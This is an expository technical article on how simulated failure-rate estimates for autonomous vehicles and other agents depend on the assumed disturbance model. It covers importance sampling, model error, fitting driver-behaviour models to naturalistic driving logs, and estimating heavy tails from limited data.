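# How Failure-Rate Estimates for Autonomous Agents Depend on the Assumed Disturbance Model

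## What a simulated failure rate measures

A simulated failure rate is an estimate of how often an autonomous agent, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, fails. Engineers run the agent many times in a computer simulation and estimate the probability that a run ends in a collision or another predefined failure. They use simulation because a well-designed agent rarely fails, and waiting for failures on real roads or in real airspace is slow, expensive and dangerous. The result depends on both the agent and what the engineers assume it will encounter: how other drivers behave, how large the sensor errors are, and how often pedestrians step into the road. If those assumptions are wrong, the failure rate will be wrong too, and running more simulations under the same assumptions will not correct it.

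The agent under test is the system whose failure rate the engineers want to estimate. The simulator is the program that advances the agent and its surroundings in small time steps. A disturbance is anything random that affects the outcome and that the agent does not control, such as another driver's sudden braking or an error in the measured position of a pedestrian. A failure is an event that the engineers define over the whole run. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The survey covers methods that look for any failure, methods that look for the most probable failure, and methods that estimate the failure rate, which is the total probability of failure.

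### From disturbances to a probability

To compute a failure probability, engineers need a nominal disturbance model, which is the probability distribution they assume for disturbances in ordinary operation. They can fit one to recorded traffic or write one down from expert judgement. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) took the second approach in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, for a car turning left at a T-junction. In each time step of 0.18 seconds, each of the other drivers has a 1 in 100 chance of an unexpected moderate slowdown and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe one. They note that such numbers should come from driving data, but they had none and chose simple values. At these rates, a simulated driver makes an unexpected moderate slowdown about every 18 seconds. That is harmless for testing a search algorithm, which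 was their purpose, but the model can't be used to estimate a failure rate for real junctions.

One run of the simulator produces a trajectory, τ, which is the sequence of states s and disturbances x over k time steps. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write its probability as a product with separate factors for the agent's choices, its observations and the motion of the world. If the disturbances carry all the randomness, as Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) assume in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, the product becomes shorter:

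p(τ) = p(s₁) · d(x₁ | s₁) · d(x₂ | s₂) · … · d(xₖ | sₖ)

Here p(s₁) is the probability of the starting state and d(x | s) is the nominal probability of disturbance x in state s. The failure probability, μ, is the expectation of an indicator that equals 1 for a failing trajectory and 0 for a safe one:

μ = E[1(τ fails)] = the sum of p(τ) over all failing trajectories

With continuous disturbances, the probabilities are densities and the sum is an integral. The agent's behaviour determines which trajectories are in the sum, and the disturbance model determines how much each one adds.

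Plain Monte Carlo estimation draws N trajectories from p, simulates them, and divides the number of failures by N. It needs more runs as failures become rarer. For a relative error of ε, N must exceed (1 − μ)/(με²), where μ is the failure probability, as Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. Estimating a failure probability of one in a billion to within 10 percent therefore takes about 100 billion runs.

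Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate a failure rate. Engineers draw the disturbances from a second distribution q, under which dangerous disturbances are common, and then multiply each failure by the weight w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ). A failure that is a thousand times more likely under q than under p counts as one thousandth of a failure. Without the weights, the share of runs that fail can be almost anything, depending on the choice of q. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a commercial truck planner 2,000 times with nominal sensor noise while another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and saw no collisions. When they trained a reinforcement-learning adversary to choose the noise, 94.6 percent of runs ended in a collision. That figure measures how well the adversary finds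 collisions, not how often the truck would crash.

### Sampling error and model error

Statisticians call the weighted estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the target. The proof takes one line:

average of w(τ) · 1(τ fails) under q = sum of q(τ) · [p(τ)/q(τ)] · 1(τ fails) = sum of p(τ) · 1(τ fails) = μ

The estimate is unbiased for the failure probability under the nominal model p, whether or not p resembles the world, because the proposal q cancels out of the estimate's expected value. The only condition is that q gives some probability to every failing trajectory that has any under p. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) describes its target as "the true failure probability under the nominal distribution". It proves an upper limit on that probability which holds with a chosen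 confidence after a finite number of runs. In the paper's cruise-control test, the nominal distribution is uniform over a set of starting conditions that a simpler model classifies as safe. There is no reason to expect real following distances and speeds to be uniform, so the test demonstrates the method but doesn't bound the failure probability in real traffic.

The total error of an estimate μ̂ splits into two parts:

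μ̂ − μ(real) = [μ̂ − μ(nominal)] + [μ(nominal) − μ(real)]

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N in plain Monte Carlo. The second is model error, which does not depend on N. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer report that their method has a bias below 10 percent, but their reference value comes from 10 million Monte Carlo runs under the same nominal model, so the comparison covers only the first bracket. This is the usual practice in work on sampling algorithms. It rests on an assumption that *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) identifies in classical rare-event methods, namely that the probability distributions are precisely known.

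Suppose that an agent meets one disturbance per encounter, such as the error in its measured distance to the car ahead, and fails whenever this error exceeds 4.5 nominal standard deviations. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with the nominal standard deviation, the failure probability is 3.4 in a million encounters. If the real errors are also Gaussian but have a standard deviation 10 percent larger, the threshold is only 4.5/1.1 = 4.09 real standard deviations from zero, and the failure probability is about 21 in a million, six times as high. An error of 10 percent is typical for a standard deviation estimated from about 50 observations.

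Plain Monte Carlo needs about 29 million runs to estimate the nominal failure rate with a relative standard error of 10 percent, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2.7 to 4.1 in a million. A hundred times as many runs narrow the interval to about 3.3 to 3.5 in a million. Neither interval comes near 21 in a million, and the narrower one is more misleading because it looks more trustworthy.

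The factor of six comes from the shape of the Gaussian tail. The density at z standard deviations falls as exp(−z²/2), so the effect of a wrong standard deviation grows roughly with the square of the distance to the threshold. At 4.5 standard deviations, a 1 percent error raises the failure probability by 23 percent. If the threshold were at two standard deviations, the full 10 percent error would raise the probability only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent, a factor of about 1.5. Making an agent safer pushes its failures further into the tail, which makes the estimated failure rate more sensitive to the disturbance model.

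Sampling error can be large for long trajectories because the weight of a trajectory is a product of one ratio per step. The variance of this weight may grow exponentially with the number of steps, a problem that *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls the "curse of horizon". A badly chosen proposal can also make the estimated variance too low. As *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) explains, the sampler may produce many failures with moderate weights but miss the rare trajectories with enormous weights. Dietrich and colleagues guard against this by drawing a fraction 1 − α of the samples from the nominal model itself, which caps every weight at 1/(1 − α). These remedies all make μ̂ a better estimate of μ(nominal), but they don't correct errors in the nominal model. Where engineers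 fitted that model to limited data, they can account for one part of the model error by widening the confidence interval to include the fitting error, which *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) treats separately from the simulation error.

### How small errors add up over a trajectory

Most agents meet hundreds of disturbances in a run, and a per-step error that looks harmless can become large. An exact relation shows how. Let r(τ) be the real probability of a trajectory divided by its nominal probability. Then, provided that the nominal model rules out no failure that can really happen,

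μ(real) = μ(nominal) × the average of r(τ) over nominal failures

This is importance sampling again, with the real world as the target distribution. Engineers cannot compute the weight r(τ) because they do not know its numerator. The weight is a product over time steps, so its logarithm is a sum. One of Delecki and colleagues' test problems, a ground-collision avoidance system for the F-16 fighter, has 200 time steps. If the nominal model understates the log-probability of the disturbances by 0.01 at each step of the failing trajectories, the errors add up to 2, and the real failure probability is e² ≈ 7.4 times the nominal one.

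Errors in the model's probabilities balance over all trajectories, because a model that gives too little probability to some disturbances must give too much to others. Failing trajectories, however, are a selected group in which the disturbances tend to push the same way, so the errors can accumulate. Suppose an agent fails when the sum of 200 independent Gaussian sensor errors exceeds 4.5 standard deviations of that sum. The nominal failure probability is again 3.4 in a million. If the real sensor has a constant bias of one twentieth of a single error's standard deviation, the probability rises to about 74 in a million, a factor of 22. In a single-step problem, the same bias would raise it by only about a quarter. Even without bias, a correlation of 0.1 between successive errors that decays geometrically would widen the spread of the sum by about 10 percent and raise the failure probability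 to about 23 in a million. Checking the distribution of individual errors without their order in time would not reveal this correlation.

In reinforcement-learning theory, the simulation lemma bounds this kind of accumulation by limiting how far an error in a model's one-step predictions can change a long-run result. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the tightest version. Suppose that, at every step, the real and the modelled probability of any event differ by at most δ. The paper's argument shows that the two distributions over states still overlap by at least (1 − δ)ᵏ after k steps, so the two failure probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. For δ = 0.001 and 200 steps, that is 18 percentage points. The F-16 system fails in about 6.6 of every 100,000 runs under its nominal model, and guaranteeing an error smaller than that rate over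 200 steps would require δ to be below about one in three million. The bound describes the worst case and real errors are usually smaller, but a simulator accurate to a tenth of a percent at each step still provides no useful guarantee about rare failures.

### When the calculation itself may be flawed

A wrong standard deviation is at least an error that someone can look for. Other errors lie outside the calculation altogether: a kind of disturbance that nobody put in the model, or a bug in the simulator. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on global catastrophic risks that a journal published in 2010, give a general argument about them. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind a risk estimate is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has given P(X | A). The quantity that matters is

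P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times larger than the reported risk and accounts for almost all of P(X).

*Probing the Improbable* defends one in a thousand as a modest rate of error. It cites an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. It also distinguishes flaws in the background theory, in the model and in the calculation. Its example of a flawed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7.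 A driving simulation has the same kind of flaw if it omits a type of disturbance, and modeling the other types more carefully will not reveal the omission.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flaw could just as well mean that the real risk is lower. But when the calculated value is extremely small, almost any other value is higher, so doubt pushes the estimate up. There is more reason to expect a lower real risk for agents than for catastrophes, because engineers sometimes make a disturbance model pessimistic on purpose. Instead of measuring their sensor noise, Warner and colleagues assumed a Gaussian whose spread grows with distance. They treated it as an upper bound for any sensor that meets its specification, in which case the real failure rate should be lower than the simulated one. However, capping the standard deviation is not enough to guarantee such a bound.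 They acknowledge that real sensor noise is skewed, and skewed noise with a smaller standard deviation can still produce very large errors more often than a Gaussian does.

Critics can also fairly object that P(X | not A) is close to unknowable, and Ord and colleagues concede that it is very hard to estimate. The same difficulty came up in the debate about the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in deriving the number. But rough values are enough to show when the second term matters. In the running example, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the disturbance model misses something important, and that in that case the agent fails once in 1,000 encounters. The overall failure probability is then about 13 in a million,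 of which 10 come from the possible flaw. Further simulation under the same model can't reduce those 10, but independent evidence can, as Ord and colleagues point out. Operators of cars and aircraft can collect such evidence in the field, which is impossible for world-ending disasters.

### Comparing two versions under one model

The estimate is still useful. The assurance company DNV, whose staff took part in the work of Dietrich and colleagues, argues in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that a conditional guarantee is valuable evidence when its assumptions are explicit and open to challenge. A simulated failure can also reveal a fault in the planner, whatever the failure's probability. In one set of 300 runs with a learned noise distribution, Warner and colleagues found nine collisions and classed five as planner failures because the truck could still have braked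 in time.

Simulated failure rates are most often used to compare systems. Warner and colleagues tested the commercial planner and the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula, under the same noise model. The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1 percent of runs and the commercial planner in none. This ranking is convincing even if neither rate is right for real trucks. If version A fails only under disturbances that also make version B fail, A is guaranteed to be at least as safe as B under every disturbance model.

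An error in the disturbance model can reverse the ranking of two versions that fail for different reasons. Suppose version A fails when the sensor error exceeds 4.5 standard deviations under the nominal Gaussian model. Version B filters its sensor data better but brakes later, and it fails when the car ahead brakes more than 4.4 standard deviations harder than average. Under that model, A fails 3.4 times per million encounters and B fails 5.4 times. If the standard deviation of the real sensor errors is 10 percent larger than the model assumes, and the braking model is correct, B's rate stays the same but A fails 21 times per million, about four times as often as B.

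A bound from Lobel and Parr also applies here. If someone picks the version that looks better under a wrong model, their loss is at most the sum of the model's errors for the two versions. The ranking therefore cannot reverse if the nominal gap is larger than that sum. The gap between A and B is 2 in a million, and the model error for A alone is 18 in a million, so the bound does not rule out a reversal. For the commercial planner and the car-following formula, a reversal would require combined errors of about 40 percentage points.

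## Fitting behaviour models to driving logs

Engineers can replace guessed disturbance probabilities with measured ones by fitting the model to naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of drivers who were not told how to drive. They choose the recordings, extract relevant events, such as another car cutting in, describe each event with a set of variables, fit a probability distribution to them, and check it on data not used in the fit. Each step discards information, some of which affects how often the simulated agent crashes.

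Much of the published work draws on the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, in which 2,842 vehicles around Ann Arbor, Michigan, logged 34.9 million miles. Only 98 of the vehicles, all sedans, carried the camera and recorder that measure distances to surrounding cars.

### Distributions over a few event variables

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, modelled cars that cut in front of an automated vehicle. They found 403,581 lane changes in the Ann Arbor data and kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing. They described each event by the speed of the car cutting in, the gap R, and the time to collision (TTC), which is R divided by the closing speed. They modelled 1/R and 1/TTC so that dangerously short gaps and times would fall in the upper tail.

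They drew speeds directly from the recorded values. For 1/R, they compared 17 standard distributions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. They chose a Pareto distribution, whose tail falls off slowly, as a power of the value. For 1/TTC, the BIC values of a Pareto and an exponential distribution differed by only 0.23 percent, so they chose the exponential for simplicity and let its mean vary with speed.

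They report that importance sampling made testing 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than naturalistic driving, but only part of this speed-up came from the sampling. For conflicts, in which the two cars come within a set distance of each other, the total speed-up was 2,770-fold. Sampling contributed a factor of 16, since 364 weighted runs matched the precision of 5,900 plain ones. The rest came from leaving out the ordinary driving between closing lane changes, which averaged 7.64 miles.

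Car following needs a new disturbance at every time step. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, extracted 163,332 events and modelled the acceleration a of the car in front from its current acceleration and speed v:

a(k+1) = h₀ + h₁ · a(k) + h₂ · v(k) + u

Here u is Gaussian noise, drawn independently at each step of 0.3 seconds. The fitted values, h₁ = 0.85 and a noise standard deviation of 0.39, imply that the acceleration of the car in front has a standard deviation of about 0.75 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s², which drivers can reach in an emergency stop, is eight standard deviations from the mean, so the model gives it a probability below one in a thousand trillion at any moment. The simulated crash rate is almost certainly too low in this respect. The fitting method also gives less weight to outliers, and a rare hard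 stop looks like one. The reported speed-ups range from about 300 for conflicts to more than 100,000 for crashes and injuries.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario*, returned to the lane changes because ordinary driving dominates the fit of any single distribution. They cut the range of each variable into intervals and fitted each interval separately, a method called a piecewise mixture:

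f(x) = π₁ · f₁(x) + π₂ · f₂(x) + … + πₖ · fₖ(x)

Each fᵢ is zero outside its own interval, and πᵢ is the share of the data that falls inside it. The parameters of the tail piece therefore depend only on tail data. For 1/R they used three exponential pieces, and for 1/TTC a mixture of two normal distributions in the body and an exponential in the tail. The estimated crash probability was 0.74 in a million per lane change. Estimating it took 7,840 samples on average, compared with 12,320 with a single exponential and about 55 million with plain Monte Carlo. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) also reports a speed-up of almost four orders of magnitude.

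The change in the crash probability matters more than the saving in samples. Zhao and colleagues' stopping rule needs about 41/μ plain runs for a crash probability μ, and their crash estimate needed the equivalent of 47.1 million miles, or 6.2 million lane changes. That implies a crash probability of about 6.7 in a million, nine times the later figure, although both studies used the same recordings. Both also simulated a car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, but the car's settings may have differed, so the new fit may not explain the whole difference.

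If 0.74 in a million events cause a crash, the expected number of crashes among the 173,692 recorded events is about 0.13. The estimated crash probability therefore depends on how the fitted curve extends beyond the data, which is the problem extreme value methods address.

Both lane-change models draw the gap and the time to collision (TTC) independently at a given speed, because the gap had little visible effect on TTC in the data as a whole. Suppose that one lane change in 1,000 has a gap under 5 metres and one in 1,000 has a TTC under one second. Under independence, one in a million has both. If 1 percent of the short-gap lane changes also have a short TTC, the true figure is ten in a million, and a plot of all the data would not show the difference. If drivers accept short gaps only when they are closing slowly, assuming independence makes the estimated failure rate too high. Zhao and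 colleagues also assume that the car cutting in keeps a constant speed, which excludes drivers who cut in and then brake, and so lowers the estimated rate.

### Tables of each driver's next action

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, simulated continuous highway traffic instead of single events. They used only highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s, on dry roads in daylight, from the Ann Arbor data and an earlier Michigan study of 108 drivers. They sorted the data into six situations, such as free driving, car following and cutting in. For each combination of speeds and gaps, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions: a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s².

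In the simulation, every background driver draws an action from these tables once a second. The probability of all N drivers' actions u in traffic state s is a product:

P(u₁, …, u_N | s) = P(u₁ | s) · P(u₂ | s) · … · P(u_N | s)

An agent built from standard car-following and lane-changing formulas crashed once per 513,000 miles in this traffic, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning crashed once per 1.54 million miles. Feng and colleagues compare these figures with one crash per 479,000 highway miles for US drivers, but the human figure presumably includes driving at night and in rain, while the simulated traffic does not. They validated the simulated traffic by comparing its speeds and gaps with those in the recordings over about 20,000 simulated kilometres. The first agent's expected number of crashes over that distance is about 0.02, so the check covers ordinary traffic and provides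 little evidence about crashes.

The tables leave out several things that can change the crash rate:

- No background driver can brake harder than 4 m/s², so the estimate omits every crash that requires harder braking.
- In car following, the state contains speeds and distance but not the driver's current acceleration. If hard braking has a 1 in 1,000 chance each second, three seconds of it in a row have a chance of about one in a billion. A real driver who has started to brake hard will probably continue, so long stops are far too rare in the model.
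- All drivers share the same tables. A reckless or distracted driver stays that way for a whole trip, but a simulated one behaves like a new, randomly chosen driver every second. This also makes runs of bad behaviour too rare.
- Drivers act simultaneously and independently, so two cars can move into the same space at once. Real drivers sometimes notice each other and abort, which means that this assumption can make the crash rate too high.

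Small errors in the tables also build up over time. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For traffic generated from the raw tables, the distance between the simulated and real speed distributions was 0.786. They then looked for the smallest change to the tables that would make the long-run distribution of speeds match the recorded one. The adjusted tables reduced the distance to 0.147.

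They also tested one agent in two versions of highway traffic, both fitted to Michigan driving data. In SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator whose driver model is designed to avoid accidents, the agent had no crashes in 5 million runs of 400 metres. In the corrected table-based traffic it had 276 crashes, or one per 4,500 miles. This is about a hundred times the rate that Feng and colleagues found for an agent built from the same two formulas. The two agents may have had different settings, so the traffic models may not explain all of the difference. But a crash rate a hundred times that of human drivers suggests that either the agent is poor or the background traffic is too dangerous, and matching the distribution of speeds is not enough to determine which. NeuralNDE, a later traffic model, uses human crash records to distinguish the two.

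Some of Yan and colleagues' choices tend to have the opposite effect. Their smoothing step leaves out states that inevitably lead to a crash, and where they have no data, the simulated drivers follow formulas designed to avoid collisions.

### Learned driving policies

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) replaced the tables with neural networks trained on NGSIM, a US government collection of vehicle trajectories extracted from highway video. The simplest way to imitate drivers is to train a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. Such a network performs poorly once its own errors carry it into situations missing from the data.

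O'Kelly and colleagues instead used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks. The generator drives simulated cars. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the recordings. Training rewards the generator with −log(1 − D), which is large when the discriminator classifies simulated driving as real. Because the generator drives during training, it also learns from states that no recorded driver reached, where there is no human action to compare with its own.

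To turn this into a probability distribution, they trained several generators and fitted a Gaussian to the 404 weights in the last layer. Each simulation draws one set of weights for the five cars around the agent. They assumed the starting conditions rather than fitting them to data. For example, they drew each car's speed separately from a range of 10 to 20 m/s.

They estimated how often the minimum TTC fell below a threshold during a drive of about 2 kilometres:

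| Agent | Threshold | Plain Monte Carlo, per million runs | Importance sampling, per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar-based | 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| Lidar-based | 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 |
| Camera-based | 0.22 s | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 |

These figures are probabilities that the minimum time to collision (TTC) falls below a threshold, so they only approximate crash probabilities. O'Kelly and colleagues measured TTC from the centre of the agent's car, so it is still positive when two cars touch. One of their published videos shows a crash with a minimum TTC of 0.56 seconds, and another shows a run that reached 0.23 seconds without a crash. Raising the threshold by 0.06 seconds makes the lidar-based agent 150 times as likely to fall below it.

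Unlike the tables, this model keeps a driver's style constant throughout a run, but it gives all five cars the same style. If 1 percent of draws produce a reckless driver, five separate draws would put at least one reckless driver in about 5 percent of runs, while a shared draw would do so in only 1 percent. Sharing therefore lowers the failure rate when one reckless driver is enough to cause a failure, and raises it when several must act together. Drawing starting speeds separately probably raises the rate, because neighbouring cars in real traffic tend to travel at similar speeds. The Gaussian describes how much networks differ when researchers train them repeatedly on the same data, and drivers may differ from one another by more or less than that. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated probability is only as meaningful as the base distribution, but argue that the method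 can still find dangerous scenarios when that distribution is wrong.

In other learned models, the design determines the tail of the distribution. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Learning-based Stochastic Driving Model for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, trained a network to predict the 5th to 95th percentiles of a driver's next acceleration, then smoothed them into a distribution with Gaussian curves of fixed width. An acceleration more than four of those widths below the 5th percentile gets a probability of at most 3 in 100,000, regardless of the driving data. The study also found that, for 60 of 66 drivers, a model of that driver alone had a lower error than a model pooling all drivers.

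### Errors in the recordings

Logs usually contain positions, and engineers calculate speeds and accelerations from them. The calculation magnifies noise, as *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) warns. If each position has an independent error of 10 centimetres and the camera takes ten frames a second, the calculated acceleration has an error of about 24 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity. In raw NGSIM data from the US-101 highway, *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) shows a driver apparently switching between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. A model fitted to such data would produce far too many violent manoeuvres.

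Smoothing removes the noise but also makes real emergency manoeuvres look milder. Zhao and colleagues averaged the car-following accelerations over 16 samples (1.6 seconds), so a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² for 0.8 seconds appears to brake at no more than 3 m/s². Yan and colleagues discarded trajectories with severe oscillations in speed or position, which could include real swerves and stops.

Tracking errors are also worse in some traffic conditions. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) compared NGSIM trajectories with the original video and found problems at almost every shockwave, a wave of braking that travels backwards through dense traffic. It also found large position errors for tall vehicles, such as buses, that hide part of themselves from the camera. The data are therefore least reliable for braking, the behaviour that matters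 most in modelling rear-end crashes.

A fitted model also depends on where and when the driving was recorded. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) used the NGSIM recording of the I-80 highway, which covers about 500 metres of road from 4:00 to 4:15 p.m. on April 13, 2005. The recording has 3,366 vehicle trajectories but only one afternoon's weather and traffic. The Michigan data cover far more driving, but mostly in one region. Models of the participants' own driving, such as Liu and colleagues', also depend on who took part, and people may drive more carefully in a car that records them. The lane-change models avoid that last problem because they describe the surrounding drivers, who had no reason to know about the recording.

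All these drivers shared the road almost entirely with other humans. As O'Kelly and colleagues note, such data don't show how people interact with automated vehicles. If drivers learn that an automated car always yields, they may cut in front of it more often and with smaller gaps, and a model fitted to older traffic would underestimate the car's crash rate.

### Checking the fit where it matters

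The usual test of a fitted model is its average log-likelihood on held-out data, the mean logarithm of the probability (or density) the model assigned to each recorded event. Rare events hardly affect this average. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre has a true probability of one in a million and the model's estimate is a hundred times too low. Each occurrence reduces the total log-likelihood by ln(100) ≈ 4.6, but the error lowers the average by less than five millionths. A test set of 100,000 events would probably not contain the manoeuvre.

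Zhao and colleagues had to choose between a Pareto and an exponential distribution for 1/TTC. Two such distributions can have nearly the same average log-likelihood but differ greatly in how often they produce extreme values. Suppose the data follow a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 0.1. An exponential distribution with the same mean has an average log-likelihood only about 0.005 lower, but values above 10 times the mean are 12 times as common under the Pareto, and values above 15 times the mean are 180 times as common. Over 173,692 events, the gap in log-likelihood adds up to about 930, which is overwhelming evidence for the Pareto, although it looks trivial as an average or a percentage.

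Other scores have the same limitation. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) found that, for some properties of the far tail, no scoring function can reward a correct statement under the conditions they considered. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds that even where a suitable score exists, evaluating rare events can take very large samples.

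The way engineers split the data matters too. Liu and colleagues held out a random 5 percent, so the same drivers could appear in both training and test data, and the test could not show how the model performs on new drivers. For readers to judge a failure rate based on a fitted model, its developers should report:

- where, when and in what conditions the recordings took place, how many drivers they include, and how many events each filter removed
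- how they smoothed the data, with the hardest braking before and after
- which variables, drivers and time steps the model treats as independent, and whether that holds among the dangerous events alone
- any hard limits, such as a maximum braking rate, and what simulated drivers do in states without data
- how well the model predicts drivers and places that were absent from the fit
- predicted and recorded counts of hard braking, short gaps and short times to collision, at thresholds up to the most extreme recorded value
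- the share of the estimated failure probability that comes from disturbances more extreme than any in the recordings
- the failure rate under every other distribution that fits the data about as well

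## Estimating the tail from near misses

Recordings of ordinary driving determine the middle of a fitted distribution much better than its tail, where most failures lie. The agent in the earlier example fails when the error in its measured distance exceeds 4.5 standard deviations. If the errors are Gaussian, it fails 3.4 times per million encounters. A Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but its tail falls off more slowly. If the errors follow that distribution, with the same mean and standard deviation, the agent fails about once per 1,000 encounters, or about 300 times as often.

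| Error exceeds | Gaussian, per million | Student t, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 22,800 | 24,700 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1,350 | 5,900 |
| 4.5 standard deviations | 3.4 | 1,070 |

Among 100 recorded errors, about two would exceed two standard deviations under either model, and probably none would exceed three. A few thousand recorded errors would distinguish the two models, but many other models would still fit the data and differ beyond the largest recorded error. Without an assumption about the shape of the tail, n independent errors that all stay below the threshold only rule out failure probabilities above about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out failure probabilities above 3.4 in a million would take about 880,000 independent errors, all below the threshold.

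A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light otherwise. The Gaussian has a light tail, while the t distribution has a heavy tail that falls as a power, x^(−α), where the tail index α equals the degrees of freedom. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

### One large jump or many small shifts

Agents usually meet many disturbances in a run, and the tail of each one's distribution can affect their sum. In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) studied the probability p that the sum of n independent draws from one distribution exceeds a high level γ. They cut off the distribution above a value u and calculated how much p changed. Engineers make a similar cut whenever they simulate only values that appear in their recordings.

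With a heavy power-law tail, the sum usually becomes extreme because a single draw is enormous and the rest are ordinary. If each draw has mean m, then

p ≈ n · P(X > γ − nm)

A cut-off well below γ − nm makes that jump impossible, and the paper proves that the estimate then omits almost all of p as n grows. With a light tail, the sum becomes extreme because many draws each shift a little in the same direction. Very large single values hardly contribute, so a cut-off that grows only with the logarithm of n is usually high enough.

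The paper's experiments show the same contrast. With p near 1 in 100,000, removing the top 0.1 percent of a t distribution with 2.5 or 4 degrees of freedom eliminated nearly all of the estimated probability. Further experiments replaced the true distribution with finite samples. For sums of 10 draws, 1,000 observations gave reasonable estimates for light tails, but even 100,000 gave estimates that were far too low for heavy tails. For sums of 100 draws and p near 1 in 10 million, most estimates for the heaviest tails were close to zero even with 100 million observations.

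They also derive rough rules for how much data is needed. A power-law tail requires more than n/p observations, and an exponential tail requires about n^(1 + √(2 ln(1/p)/n)). For n = 100 and p = 1 in 100,000, that is more than 10 million observations for the power law and about 900 for the exponential. Distributions with tails between these two types can be as hard to estimate as power laws. The log-normal has a lighter tail than any power law, yet its estimates were worse than those for a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail.

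Tail shape matters much less for the agent whose failure depends on the sum of 200 sensor errors than for one that can fail from a single bad measurement. The agent fails when the sum exceeds 4.5 of the sum's standard deviations, so a single error would have to reach about 64 of its own standard deviations to cause failure alone. If the errors follow the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the chance that any of the 200 does so is about 0.5 in a million, compared with a total failure probability of 3.4 in a million with Gaussian errors.

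A confidence interval does not always show that tail data are missing. Engineers often compute one with the bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the recorded data, repeats the estimate on each, and uses the spread of the results. In Huang, Lam and Liu's tests, nominal 95 percent intervals for Gaussian inputs contained the true value more than 90 percent of the time, even with 100 observations. Their widths were up to 10,000 times the probability itself, which correctly indicated that the estimate was very uncertain. For a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the intervals missed the true value far too often with fewer than 10 million observations. Resampling cannot produce a value larger than the largest one recorded, so the intervals were too narrow as well as too low.

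Fitting a curve to the tail of each resample helped, but the result depended on where the tail began. The curve was the generalised Pareto distribution, which is standard for values above a high threshold. With a million observations, a maximum-likelihood fit to the top 0.5 percent gave intervals that contained the true value in 97 percent of trials, while intervals from a fit to the top 5 percent never contained it. The t distribution only approximately follows the fitted curve across the top 5 percent, and more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

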